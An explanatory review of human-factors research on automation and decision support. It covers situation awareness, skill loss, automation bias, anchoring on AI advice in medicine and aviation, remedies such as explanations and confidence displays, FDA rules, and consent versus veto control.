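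Endsley's automation conundrum is that the more reliable a system becomes, the less likely its operators are to be aware of critical information and able to take over. A nurse whose pump has worked for three years has good reason to watch it less and spend more time on other patients, and on most nights this is better for the patients.

Automation can also remove or hide the signs that people used to rely on. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 over the Pacific in which an engine gradually lost power. The autopilot compensated, so the pilot did not notice the problem until the autopilot could no longer do so, and the aircraft stalled and fell thousands of feet. Bainbridge warned in 1983 that an automatic controller can camouflage a fault by correcting for it. The drug pump that holds a bleeding patient's blood pressure steady hides the blood loss in the same way.

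Some of the signs people lose when a system takes over are physical. In experiments by Wickens and Kessel around 1980, people who steered a moving target noticed a change in how it responded sooner than people who watched an autopilot steer it. The researchers thought that part of the advantage came from the feel of the control stick, which the watchers did not have. A designer can sometimes restore such feedback, for example by making the pump's rising dose as prominent on the screen as the steady pressure.

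The fourth explanation concerns what people do with information they have seen. Someone who must choose a road has to compare each petrol estimate with the four gallons to reach an answer. Someone who is given an answer can read the same estimates and agree without making the comparison. Kaber and Endsley call the second person a passive information processor, meaning an operator who watches another controller's actions and accepts or rejects them. A monitor, by contrast, waits for a critical event, such as a temperature passing its limit. A doctor who approves doses all day is mainly a passive information processor, while the nurse at the pump is mainly a monitor.

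The 1995 experiment bears mostly on this fourth explanation. Participants still knew the basic facts but understood the situation less well, whereas people whose attention had lapsed, or who had trusted the system too much to look at the screen, should have missed the facts too. Changed feedback is also an unlikely cause, because choosing a road from written estimates involves no engine noise or control stick that automation could take away. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the shift to passive processing was "most likely responsible" for the lower awareness.

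Endsley and Kiris reached this conclusion partly by elimination, so it holds for their task and not for automation in general. A short session provides little evidence about vigilance during a twelve-hour night shift, or about the trust that builds up over years. Each step up the scale also gave the person both less authority and less reason to think, and the results cannot show which of these mattered. An experiment could separate them by leaving every decision to the doctors but requiring half of them to write down their own diagnosis before seeing the software's.

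### Skills that people no longer practise

Skill loss takes longer than a laboratory session, so the 1995 experiment could not test it. Bainbridge had made the main argument about operators of industrial plants twelve years earlier. Physical skills deteriorate without use, she wrote, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring an automatic process may now be an inexperienced one. If he takes over, he may overcorrect, wait for the process to respond, and correct again, which can make the process oscillate.

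An operator who takes over from an automated system also needs more skill than he had before automation, because he usually takes over when something has gone wrong and the situation calls for unusual actions. In Bainbridge's view, he should be more skilled and less busy than average at that moment, but automation tends to produce the opposite. The more rarely a system fails, the less practice the operator gets, so the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training.

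Bainbridge applied the argument to thinking as well. People recall knowledge more easily if they use it often, and they learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing the results. Former manual operators monitored the first automatic plants, and she warned that these plants relied on skills that later generations would not have. She also noted that operators need time to build up their knowledge of the plant's current state. In some plants they came in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system doesn't have that time.

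Monitoring is also difficult. A company installs a computer because it can do the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that the computer is working properly. If the computer processes more information than a person can, and faster, the operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they look acceptable. A doctor is in the same position when software combines two hundred measurements into one diagnosis.

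In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation switched on. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand had held up fairly well. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding the next step in the navigation and recognising an instrument failure. Pilots who said they followed along closely while the automation flew did better at these tasks. This fits Endsley and Kiris's 1995 account, in which people suffer most where the system does their thinking, though pilots' reports of their own attention are weaker evidence than an experiment that controls it.

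The most discussed medical evidence is a study of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) published *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. At the end of 2021, four centres in Poland introduced software that marks suspected growths on the live image. The doctor decides whether a marked spot is a growth and whether to remove it, so the software is decision support in the strict sense. Afterwards the centres did some examinations with the software and some without.

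The researchers compared examinations without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. They looked at how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer:

| Examinations | Number | Adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before the software arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after it arrived | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after it arrived | 734 | 25.3% |

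Unaided detection fell by 6 percentage points, or about a fifth (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 points). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After adjustment for differences such as the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma without AI were still about 30% lower in the later period.

The fall is large enough to matter to patients, but the study cannot show that the software caused it. In the later period, the date of the examination determined whether doctors used the software, but this does not help compare the two periods. Anything else that changed at the end of 2021 could have contributed. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more hurried or tired.

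The last row of the table raises another doubt. Even with the software, the doctors found adenomas less often than they had without it a few months earlier, although randomised trials have generally found that such software raises detection. Either the software helped unusually little at these centres, or something other than lost skill made adenomas harder to find or less common among the later patients. In the second case, that probably also caused part of the fall in unaided detection.

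Three months is also a short time for doctors with thousands of examinations behind them to lose a skill. They may have got used to waiting for a mark on the screen and searched less actively on days without the software. That change of habit might reverse quickly, whereas lost skill would need retraining. A trial that randomly assigned doctors to work with or without the software for some months, then tested them all without it, could show whether the software caused the decline. Continuing to test them without it would help distinguish a change of habit from a loss of skill.

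### Ten levels and sudden returns to manual control

Endsley continued the laboratory work with Kaber, using the ten-level scale that separates monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. Thirty university students played a simple game, adapted from one by Tulga and Sheridan, in which boxes of different sizes and colours moved at different speeds towards the centre of a screen. They earned rewards for eliminating boxes and penalties for those that reached the centre. A partly processed box earned nothing, and there were always more boxes than anyone could handle, so the students needed a strategy.

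Each student played four ten-minute trials. In two of them, control switched from the automation to the student three times, at random moments, for one minute each time. In the other two, the experimenters froze the game three times and asked the student questions about it. With 120 trials spread over ten levels, each level would have had about six trials of each kind if the split was even. With so few trials per level, a few unusually good or bad players could have affected the comparison between levels.

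Help with carrying out actions made the clearest difference in normal play. Students processed far more boxes under action support and batch processing, which left the strategy to them, than under manual control. Processing a box is routine work that a computer does quickly, and the student does not have to check or interpret anything. The time saved goes into deciding which box to process next.

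Three of the ten levels differ only in who generates the options. The person generates them in batch processing, the person and the computer do so together in decision support, and the computer does so in the rigid system. In all three, the person selects an option and the computer implements it. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* found that performance was significantly worse when the person and the computer generated options together than when either did so alone.

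Kaber and Endsley attribute this to overload. A student who shares the job still has to think of a strategy, then read the computer's suggestions and compare them with her own while the boxes keep moving. Earlier cockpit studies that Endsley and Kiris reviewed in 1993 are consistent with this explanation. In one, pilots who had to request an expert system's advice performed worse overall than pilots who had no advice, but pilots who received it automatically performed better. In another, displaying the probability of each option sped up decisions only when the probabilities were clearly different. When they were close, people took longer than they did with no probabilities.

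When students and the computer generated options together, the students dealt with about as many boxes whether they, the computer or both made the final selection.

Joint strategy looks better when measured by how many boxes students overlooked. They overlooked the most under manual control and the fewest under the rigid system and under automated decision making, in which the person and computer generate options together and the computer selects one. Kaber and Endsley attributed part of the reduction to joint planning. Which measure matters more depends on the job. Speed may matter more in a warehouse, but on a hospital ward it is better for a nurse to treat patients a little more slowly and forget none of them.

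When the automation handed back control, students recovered best if they had been taking part in the implementation. They recovered worst after automated decision making and after batch processing, which had been among the best levels while the computer worked. At both of these levels, the students or the computer had lined up boxes in advance. Students then took longer to regain control and dealt with fewer boxes during the manual minute. Kaber and Endsley suggest that planning ahead drew the students' attention to future boxes and away from what the system was doing at that moment.

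This finding complicates the case for decision support, because the 1987 and 1999 scales define it differently. A doctor keeps the part of the job that helped the students recover only if she sets up the drip herself instead of leaving it to the pump. The game also tested an easy kind of failure, in which the computer stopped and the student took over. A real system can carry on giving plausible but wrong answers, so the person first has to realise that it has failed.

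### Conflicting results on awareness

Both experiments found differences in understanding but not in the perception of basic facts, and the differences were in opposite directions. In 1995, people understood less when the system took over more of the decision. In the game, students understood more at the four levels where the computer made or shared the selection, including full automation, than at the other levels or under manual control. Their workload was also lower when the computer took over the selection.

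Workload probably explains much of the conflict. Automation gives people more time to understand what is going on, but it also removes their reason to think about it. The students had too many boxes to deal with, and those who had to plan, choose and monitor had little time left to look at the whole screen. Relieving them of the choice gave them that time. A person choosing a road from three written options is less likely to be short of time, so losing the reason to think would matter more. If this is right, slowing the game down should shrink or reverse the advantage of the higher levels of automation.

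The game results pose a more serious problem for the 1995 account, which attributes slow recovery to low awareness. Students under automated decision making had some of the best scores for understanding but some of the worst recoveries. The questions tested whether they knew which boxes had priority and which were finished, and knowing this evidently did not help them resume manual play quickly. The experimenters measured awareness and recovery in separate trials, so they could not check whether the students who understood more recovered faster.

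Kaber, Onal and Endsley (2000) studied a more realistic job in *Design of Automation for Telerobots*. Participants controlled a simulated robot that handled nuclear material, at five levels of automation and with occasional failures. Higher levels improved performance in normal operation and reduced workload, but intermediate levels kept situation awareness higher and led to better manual control after a failure. This matches the 1995 result but conflicts with the result from the game.

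One possible reason is that operating a robot arm leaves more time to think than a screen full of moving boxes, so the operators gained less from being relieved of decisions. The questions may matter too, since knowing which boxes have priority is different from knowing what a robot is doing and why. We can't tell from the three experiments alone which explanation is right, because they differ in task, time pressure, awareness questions and the levels compared. The conflicting results mean that a level of automation that kept people informed in one job may leave them confused in another, and that the time people have to think is one of the first things for a designer to check.

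## How advice shapes a decision the person still makes

Unlike the automation in Kaber and Endsley's game, decision support usually keeps giving advice when it fails, so the person has to notice which advice is wrong. They still make the decision and can reject the advice, but in one well-known experiment people followed wrong recommendations about two-thirds of the time, even though the correct information was on the same screen.

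Advice affects a decision well before the person makes it. Suppose the software on a hospital ward displays "infection, 70%" and recommends a drug. The doctor looks first at the evidence on infection, such as the white blood cell count, and later or never at the surgical drain, where fresh blood would show. On her own she might have put the chance of infection at 30%, but after seeing 70% she settles on a number in between. Because the screen shows one treatment, she considers whether to give it rather than which of five would be best. Since she already has an answer, she also has less reason to order the scan that would reveal bleeding. She still signs the order, but she has skipped most of the work of making the decision herself.

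When the diagnosis is right, this saves her time without harming the patient, so researchers have concentrated on what happens when it is wrong.

### Silent aids and wrong recommendations

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared error rates in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. According to Linda Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, eighty students kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red zone. Over eight trials of about eight minutes each, 100 events required a response.

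Half the students had the aid, which announced events and recommended what to do. It gave no prompt for six events, and for six others it recommended an action that conflicted with the gauges or the map. The experimenters had told these students that the aid could make both kinds of mistake and that the instruments were always right.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
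| Correct responses to the 88 ordinary events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Missed events, of the 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong recommendations followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | none given |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The 65% is easy to misquote because the discussion in Skitka's report also gives it as the aided students' accuracy on the six unannounced events. That second use appears to be a slip, since the students missed an average of 2.44 of the six events, which is an accuracy of 59%. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) gives the rates as they appear in the table.

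Accounts of the experiment also differ on whether the aid helped. Over all 100 events, students with the aid did better than those without it. The summary of the 1999 article states that the unaided students did better, but this is true only of the 12 events on which the aid failed. The aided students gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and lost about 6 on the 12 failures, or a gain of 0.13 per ordinary event and a loss of 0.52 per failure. At those rates, the aid would stop helping overall once it failed on about one event in five. Students would probably trust a worse aid less, so the true break-even point may be at a higher failure rate. That would agree with an estimate by Wickens and Dixon, cited in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), that aids below about 70 to 75% reliability can be worse than none.

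The gain looks smaller compared with what the students could have achieved. The instruments were never wrong, so a student who treated the aid as a reminder and checked the right gauge each time would have got nearly everything right. But the aided students scored 88.7, almost exactly the 88 events that the aid handled correctly. They did not think the aid was perfect, either. On average, they guessed that it announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%.

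Skitka's explanations were that people like to save mental effort, try less hard when they share a task, and defer to computers as authorities. The questionnaire gives some support to the idea of shared responsibility. Students who said that the aid let them hand over responsibility for the gauges and the map followed more wrong recommendations (correlation 0.66) and missed more unannounced events (correlation 0.44). But they answered after the task, so students who had followed the aid may simply have been describing their own behaviour.

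Alberdi and colleagues (2009), who studied alerting systems in health care, think the word "over-reliance" can mislead because it suggests a single fault that training would cure. Some of the behaviour it describes is reasonable. Suppose that 10 in every 100 patients on a ward bleed internally, and that an alarm detects 94% of bleeds and never goes off by mistake. If the alarm stays silent for a patient, the chance that the patient is bleeding falls from 10% to 0.7%. A nurse with a dozen patients is right to spend her time on someone else, though she will still miss a bleed now and then. Skitka's students had less excuse, because they could check a gauge with little effort.

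Aviation Today describes simulated flights in which a false engine-fire warning came on. Before the flight, the experimenters had reminded the pilots of five other signs that would accompany a real fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down an engine anyway, although they wrote on a questionnaire afterwards that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and Heers (1998) also found that pilots explaining their decisions were likely to "remember" signs that had never appeared. When a hospital or airline investigates an error by asking someone why they agreed with the computer, that person may therefore sincerely report evidence that they only expected to see.

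In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments and concluded that both experts and novices become complacent about automation when other tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice does not prevent this.

### How far a number moves an expert

Some recommendations can only be followed or not, but much professional advice comes as a number, and a person can move part of the way towards it. Because of an effect psychologists call anchoring, people who see a figure before they make a judgment tend to end up closer to it than they otherwise would, even if the figure is irrelevant.

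The usual measure of how far advice moves a person's estimate is the weight of advice, w = (F − I)/(A − I), where I is the person's initial estimate, A is the advice and F is the final estimate. A doctor who starts at 30%, sees the software's estimate of 70% and settles on 50% has a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means she kept her initial estimate, and 1 means she adopted the software's.

Moving towards advice is often right. Suppose a doctor moves a fraction w of the way from her own estimate to the software's. If their errors are independent and neither leans consistently high or low, her average squared error is smallest at w = a/(a + b), where a is her own typical squared error and b is the software's. If the two are equally accurate, she should move halfway, and if the software's squared error is twice hers, she should move a third of the way. With advice from other people, the average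 is only about 30%, which is usually too little. A weight of a half therefore does not demonstrate a bias by itself, and a better test is whether people still move when the advice is bad.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) studied how AI advice affects the estimates of 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists and most with over 15 years' experience. The participants estimated what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumour cells. Two weeks later they judged the same images again, this time with a real AI system's estimate beside each one. In each round, they judged half the images under a ten-second countdown. The system was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

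The software reduced the experts' typical error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had unlimited time, and from 15.3 to 12.2 under the countdown. But a laboratory often needs to know only whether the share of tumour cells exceeds 25%, the minimum for a common method of DNA sequencing. If a pathologist wrongly passes a sample below that level, the test may miss a mutation and the patient may get the wrong drug. In 67 of the 560 judgements made with the software, the expert switched to the software's side of the 25% line, which corrected an earlier mistake 29 times and overturned a correct judgement 38 times.

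The 38 cases amount to 7% of all judgements, and earlier studies in other medical fields found rates between 6 and 11%. Some of the 38 may have nothing to do with the software. Estimates of tumour cells vary a good deal, and an expert who looks at the same image two weeks later may land on the other side of the cutoff without any advice. The experiment had no group that judged the images twice without help, which would have shown how often this happens.

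The same doubt applies to the weights in a statistical model of the final estimates, where the expert's own earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the software's had 0.44. Since both were estimating the same cells, an expert's second estimate would tend to agree with the software's even if she had never seen it. Rosbach and colleagues partly answer this doubt. The pull towards the software was weaker when its estimate was poor, but it persisted even though the experts could presumably see that some of the estimates were off.

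Under the countdown, the software's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48 and the expert's own fell from 0.57 to 0.50. Each condition had 19 wrong switches, but the average error in those cases was 27.8 points under the countdown and 19.4 without it. Nineteen cases are too few to be sure of the size of this difference.

More experienced participants relied on the software somewhat less. Experts who were confident in their unaided estimates moved less towards the software's estimates, while those who were confident in their aided estimates had moved more. Average confidence rose from 3.3 to 3.6 on a five-point scale when the software was present. An expert may well feel sure because the software agrees with her. If so, a colleague can infer very little from her certainty about how carefully she looked.

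### Describing the situation or recommending an action

If software will sometimes be wrong, its designer can still choose which part of the decision the errors affect. A system can stop at the analysis stage and show what is happening, or go on to the selection stage and recommend an action. Human-factors researchers call the first a status display and the second a command display.

In 1990, Crocoll and Coury compared two kinds of advice in a task where people identified aircraft and decided whether to engage them. One kind gave the aircraft's identity, and the other recommended an action. Both helped when they were accurate. When the advice was inaccurate, performance fell most among people who received only a recommendation and least among those who received only the aircraft's identity.

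Ice on an aircraft is a harder test because the right response depends on where the ice is. To recover from a stall caused by ice on the wing, the pilot lowers the nose and adds power, but a stall caused by ice on the tail can call for nearly the opposite. Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, divided 27 pilots into three groups of nine. One group had no aid, another had a status display that showed where the ice was, and the third had a command display that showed how to respond. Each pilot flew 20 approaches in a simulator that moved and shook like an iced aircraft. Eight approaches had ice on the wing, eight had ice on the tail and four had none. The aid was right 70% of the time.

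Accurate advice of either kind improved the pilots' handling, and wrong advice left them worse off than pilots with no aid. Wrong advice did more damage when it came as a command, and also when the pilots were unfamiliar with the type of icing. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), in *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety*, report how often the aircraft stalled:

| Condition | Stalls |
|---|---|
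| No aid | 30% |
| Aid, accurate information | 18% |
| Aid, inaccurate information | 89% |

These figures combine the status and command displays, so they do not show the difference between them. As a rough estimate, pilots using an aid that is right 70% of the time would stall on 0.7 × 18 + 0.3 × 89 = 39% of approaches, which is worse than flying without it. At the same stall rates, the aid would need to be right about 83% of the time to match flying without it.

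People rely more on an aid that is usually right. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman examined this in 2007 with a simulated military task in which participants matched targets with the units that should attack them. Some participants had an aid that only organised the information, while others had aids that also proposed decisions. The aids were right either 60% or 80% of the time. Wrong advice reduced accuracy more when the aid proposed a decision than when it organised information, and the loss was greater with the more reliable aid.

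A pilot who sees "ice on the tail" still has to recall what a tail stall feels like and how to respond, so she has a chance to notice if the controls feel wrong for that diagnosis. A pilot who sees "pull up" can obey without thinking about the tail. This would explain why the status display came out ahead, and it suggests that the advantage should disappear when a diagnosis has one standard treatment, because naming the diagnosis then amounts to recommending the treatment. On the ward, "infection" points to antibiotics about as directly as an order for them would. The status display's advantage in the cockpit is therefore a little surprising, since the ice display also had only a few possible messages, each with a matching response. Richer displays may do better still.

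Bragg and colleagues suggest that when a pilot has to respond at once, as in a stall, a command may be better even if it is sometimes wrong. They prefer the status display if she has time to think or if a wrong action would be disastrous. That advice is sensible, but the two considerations conflict in the case they studied, because a stall is both urgent and potentially disastrous.

### One option or several

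A recommendation can influence a decision even when the person is free to reject it. Layton, Smith and McCoy studied this in 1994 with a computer for planning flights around bad weather. One version let pilots sketch a route and see its consequences, another found routes that met conditions the pilot had set, and a third proposed a complete route at once. Pilots who received a proposal at the start explored less, and some accepted a poor route because of it.

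Advice can harm a decision through its timing as well as through the number of options it offers. A pilot who has already sketched two routes can compare the computer's proposal with them. If she sees the proposal before sketching any routes, she can only judge whether it looks acceptable, and a poor route can look acceptable when there is no better one to compare it with.

Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, object that most medical AI works like the third version. It presents a ready-made conclusion that competes with the doctor's own judgement, so they consider "decision support" a misnomer. They connect this with two common causes of misdiagnosis, clinging to a first impression and concluding before all the evidence is in. Doctors make both mistakes without computers, and an early answer on the screen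 makes both more likely.

Sokol and colleagues work on sepsis in children, where a single answer can leave out how a patient's condition is changing. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and it is identified by a change in the patient's condition. A child who is getting worse and a child who is recovering could have identical measurements at noon. A model that uses only those readings would give both the same prediction, although one child may soon need intensive care and the other may be nearly ready to go home. A chart of the past day would show the difference immediately. Sokol and colleagues would like software to help doctors follow and reason about these changes over time. Their article presents an argument rather than an experiment, so it doesn't show that doctors would decide better with such tools.

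Lists have drawbacks too, as Kaber and Endsley's students found when they had to weigh the computer's options against their own. Researchers have seldom compared lists with single answers. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) found that many systems in their field did the whole analysis and left the user only to accept or reject one recommendation. Most of the conversational systems they reviewed offered several options, but very few studies compared one conversational design with another.

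### Whether people do better with AI than without it

Language models can now give a single, fluent recommendation on almost any question. Qazi, Ali and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025 with 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult a chatbot's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 73% on diagnostic accuracy, compared with 85% for the doctors given only correct recommendations.

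The training evidently did not protect them from the planted errors, which is the trial's most useful result. The 12-point gap is harder to interpret because the comparison group had correct advice. Part of the gap may be the benefit of correct advice that the first group missed on three cases, and only the rest harm from the planted errors. A third group with no advice would have separated the two effects.

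In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that people with AI did better than people alone but, on average, worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses came mainly from decision tasks, while tasks in which people created something showed gains. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

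That last pattern makes sense if people need skill to know which advice to reject. A specialist who outperforms the software can pick out its mistakes and keep the rest. Someone who performs worse than the software will often override it when it is right. As models improve, they will outperform people on more decisions, and the case for having a person decide with the model's advice will depend less on accuracy and more on responsibility, or on facts that the model doesn't have.

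In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) found that people relied too little on a good cue and too much on a poor one. Eighty students sorted products into faulty and intact by the length of bars on a screen, a task the researchers had adjusted so that people could get roughly 80% right alone. Half the students then worked with a cue that was right 90% of the time and half with one that was right 70% of the time. Ideally the first group would have followed the cue and the second would have ignored it. Wiczorek and Meyer suspect that the students thought of the cue as a teammate whose opinion deserved some weight, however accurate the cue was.

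Researchers' choices about whom to exclude can also make automation bias look rarer than it is. Zhang and colleagues asked 36 students to sort shapes with suggestions that were right 82% or 50% of the time. Even correct suggestions did not make the students' decisions more efficient, and wrong ones slowed them down. But the analysis left out four students who had got fewer than half the difficult items right when the better aid was wrong. Zhang and colleagues took this as a sign that the four were not engaging with the task. A person with a strong automation bias would behave the same way, so the analysis may have excluded one participant in nine for showing the effect.

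### Remedies and what they cost

The easiest remedy is to tell people to check. Skitka tried this in a second experiment with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs, on the same flight task. Some learned that they could check the aid's recommendations against the instruments, some learned that they had to, and some learned about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them. Half of the students also saw the word "Verify" next to each recommendation.

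| Instruction | Wrong recommendations followed, of 6 |
|---|---|
| You can check | 3.84 |
| You must check | 3.31 |
| Explanation of both errors | 2.59 |

Only the explanation reliably reduced how often students followed wrong recommendations, and students who received it still followed more than four in ten of them. No instruction reduced the number of unannounced events that students missed. The "Verify" prompt had no effect, perhaps because it appeared with every recommendation and so didn't help students tell which ones were wrong.

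A second person did not help with either error. Both people were looking at the same aid. The co-pilots also had to solve multiplication problems, just as real co-pilots have other duties, so a second person with nothing else to do might catch more. When a hospital requires two signatures on an order, a second doctor who reads the same recommendation is not an independent check.

Mosier and colleagues found that imposing accountability on pilots for their decisions had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but this is a correlation, and careful pilots may both feel accountable and check more. The finding also doesn't give airlines a way to make pilots feel accountable.

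When Wiczorek and Meyer's students learned after every decision whether they had been right, they made better use of the good cue but kept following the poor one. Such feedback requires someone to know the right answer soon after the decision, which is easy in a laboratory but rare in medicine or lending.

Another approach is to have the doctor record her own diagnosis before the software shows its answer. She has then already searched for evidence, considered the options and committed to an estimate, so the software can't anchor her first judgment, and she can treat a disagreement as a reason to look again. The pathology study is not a proper test of this approach, because the experts had made their own estimates two weeks earlier and were unlikely to remember them. It does show that experts who had been right on their own could still change to a wrong answer. The drawback of recording a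 diagnosis first is that the doctor does all the diagnostic work herself, so the software's only possible benefit is a better result. That effort is justified for a biopsy that decides a cancer treatment, but doctors are unlikely to make it for three hundred routine alerts a day.

Stating how confident the software is takes much less time. The high, medium and low labels that Endsley and Kiris tested gave the fastest decisions, though speed is a poor measure of whether people reject bad advice. The icing group designed a display to continuously show pilots how reliable the system was at that moment. A confidence figure can help only if it matches the software's actual reliability, which is Sheridan's idea of calibration. If the software is wrong but displays 95% confidence, a doctor has a strong reason to stop looking.

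Designers can also show why the system recommends something. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 experiments on displays that show what an automated system is doing, why, and what it will do next. When people were responding to a system's proposals, these displays tended to improve their awareness and performance without adding to their workload. More than half of the experiments concerned military tasks, such as controlling drones, and all 17 were published before 2021.

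Studies of explanations for AI recommendations are much less consistent. Ziadeh and Knoche found that showing evidence against a recommendation made people consider it longer in some studies but only added mental effort in others. Describing the model's training data and known biases reduced automation bias in some experiments and had no effect in others. Vaccaro and colleagues found no reliable benefit from explanations or stated confidence across the experiments they combined. The pathologists made the 38 wrong switches even though their screen explained the software's estimate with example images and the cells it had detected.

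How advice affects a decision depends partly on what the user knows. According to Ziadeh and Knoche, experts rely less on the reasons for a single recommendation, because they can read the raw data themselves, and more on knowing how the model works in general. Novices often lack the knowledge to judge a reason at all. An explanation is most useful to someone who can check it quickly. A pathologist can check marked cells on an image more quickly than a list of the factors that influenced a prediction, but the marks help only if the pathologist actually counts a few of the cells.

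### Independent review in US medical rules

American law treats the ability to check a recommendation as a safeguard. Since 2016, it has exempted some decision software for health professionals from medical device rules. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software. In 2022 guidance, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which applies the law, interpreted the exemption as covering software that offers options but not software that gives a single specific recommendation. The FDA relaxed this position in January 2026. It does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives one recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, as long as the software meets the other conditions.

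There is a good argument for showing a single recommendation when only one treatment is appropriate, because adding treatments that no doctor would choose wastes her time and protects nobody. But whether only one is appropriate depends on the diagnosis, which the software may have gotten wrong. If it recommends only a treatment for infection and the patient on the ward is actually bleeding, the doctor needs to see the alternative it left out.

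The condition about independent review then matters most, but it covers only whether the doctor can check the recommendation, as Skitka's students could with every one. A manufacturer could find out whether doctors actually check by planting a few wrong recommendations in a trial with the intended users and counting how many they accept.

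## Approving or vetoing what the system has decided

When software only recommends a treatment, a doctor who ignores the recommendation leaves the patient's treatment unchanged. When the software also controls the drug pump, it chooses a dose that the doctor can accept or stop, and ignoring it can change the treatment. If the system requires her approval, the pump gives the new dose only after she accepts it, but if she has only a veto, the pump gives the dose unless she stops it.

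Suppose the software selects a higher rate for the pump. Under approval, a message on the doctor's phone asks her to confirm or reject the new rate, and the pump stays at the old rate until she confirms. There is usually no deadline, so the message can wait for an hour while she is in the operating theatre, and by then the patient may need something else. Under veto, the message also shows a countdown of perhaps two minutes, and the rate goes up when it ends unless she has pressed "stop". The rate will therefore go up even if she has left her phone at the nurses' station or is still reading the chart.

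When the human doesn't respond, a system that needs approval does nothing, while one that allows a veto carries out its decision. Under veto, a doctor who has checked the dose and agrees with it therefore leaves the same record as one who never looked at it.

A small example shows the effect of the default alone. Suppose the software proposes 100 dose changes, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong. The doctor reviews 70% of the right ones and 70% of the wrong ones in time, and judges all of those correctly.

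| | Approval | Veto |
|---|---|---|
| Right changes made | 63 | 90 |
| Right changes not made | 27 | 0 |
| Wrong changes made | 0 | 3 |
| Wrong changes stopped | 10 | 7 |

Under approval, 27 patients miss a change they needed or get it late, while under veto three patients get a wrong dose. Veto does less harm if a wrong dose is less than nine times as bad as a missed or late change. If a share p of the software's proposals is wrong, the break-even ratio is (1 − p)/p, which is 9 when 10% are wrong and 99 when 1% are wrong. The ratio does not depend on how many messages the doctor misses, as long as that number is the same in both arrangements.

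A doctor may check fewer messages when treatment goes ahead unless she vetoes it than when it needs her approval. If a treatment is waiting for her approval, a nurse will ring her, but nobody rings about a dose that went ahead on time.

Cockpit designers call the approval arrangement management by consent and the veto arrangement management by exception. Military writers say that a person who must authorise an action is "in the loop" and that one who can only abort it is "on the loop". The word "veto" also covers systems that act at once, with no countdown, then report what they did and let the person undo it. The 1978 list puts these systems at level 7 and those with a countdown at level 6. Undoing an action works well enough when the system has put a label on a map, but not when it has given a drug that has already reached the bloodstream.

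### Four drones and four arrangements

Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022), in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, compared consent and veto with manual work and plain advice. They analysed data from 41 people, who each supervised four simulated drones on four five-minute missions, one in each arrangement. The drones flew themselves over a desert town and photographed soldiers. Participants had to make sure each soldier was correctly labelled as friendly, enemy or neutral, and then choose a route without enemies for a supply convoy.

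| | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the drone does after taking a photo | nothing | suggests a label | fills in a label | fills in and files a label |
| What the participant does | chooses a label and confirms it | chooses a label and confirms it | confirms or changes the label | changes the label if she wants to |
| Targets correctly identified | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
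| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Stress (distress questionnaire) | 10.1 | 10.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| People who chose a wrong route | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Participants identified more targets, with less workload and stress, when the system needed their consent to act or they could veto its decisions than when they worked manually or received only advice. On all three measures, there was no statistically significant difference between consent and veto, or between manual work and advice.

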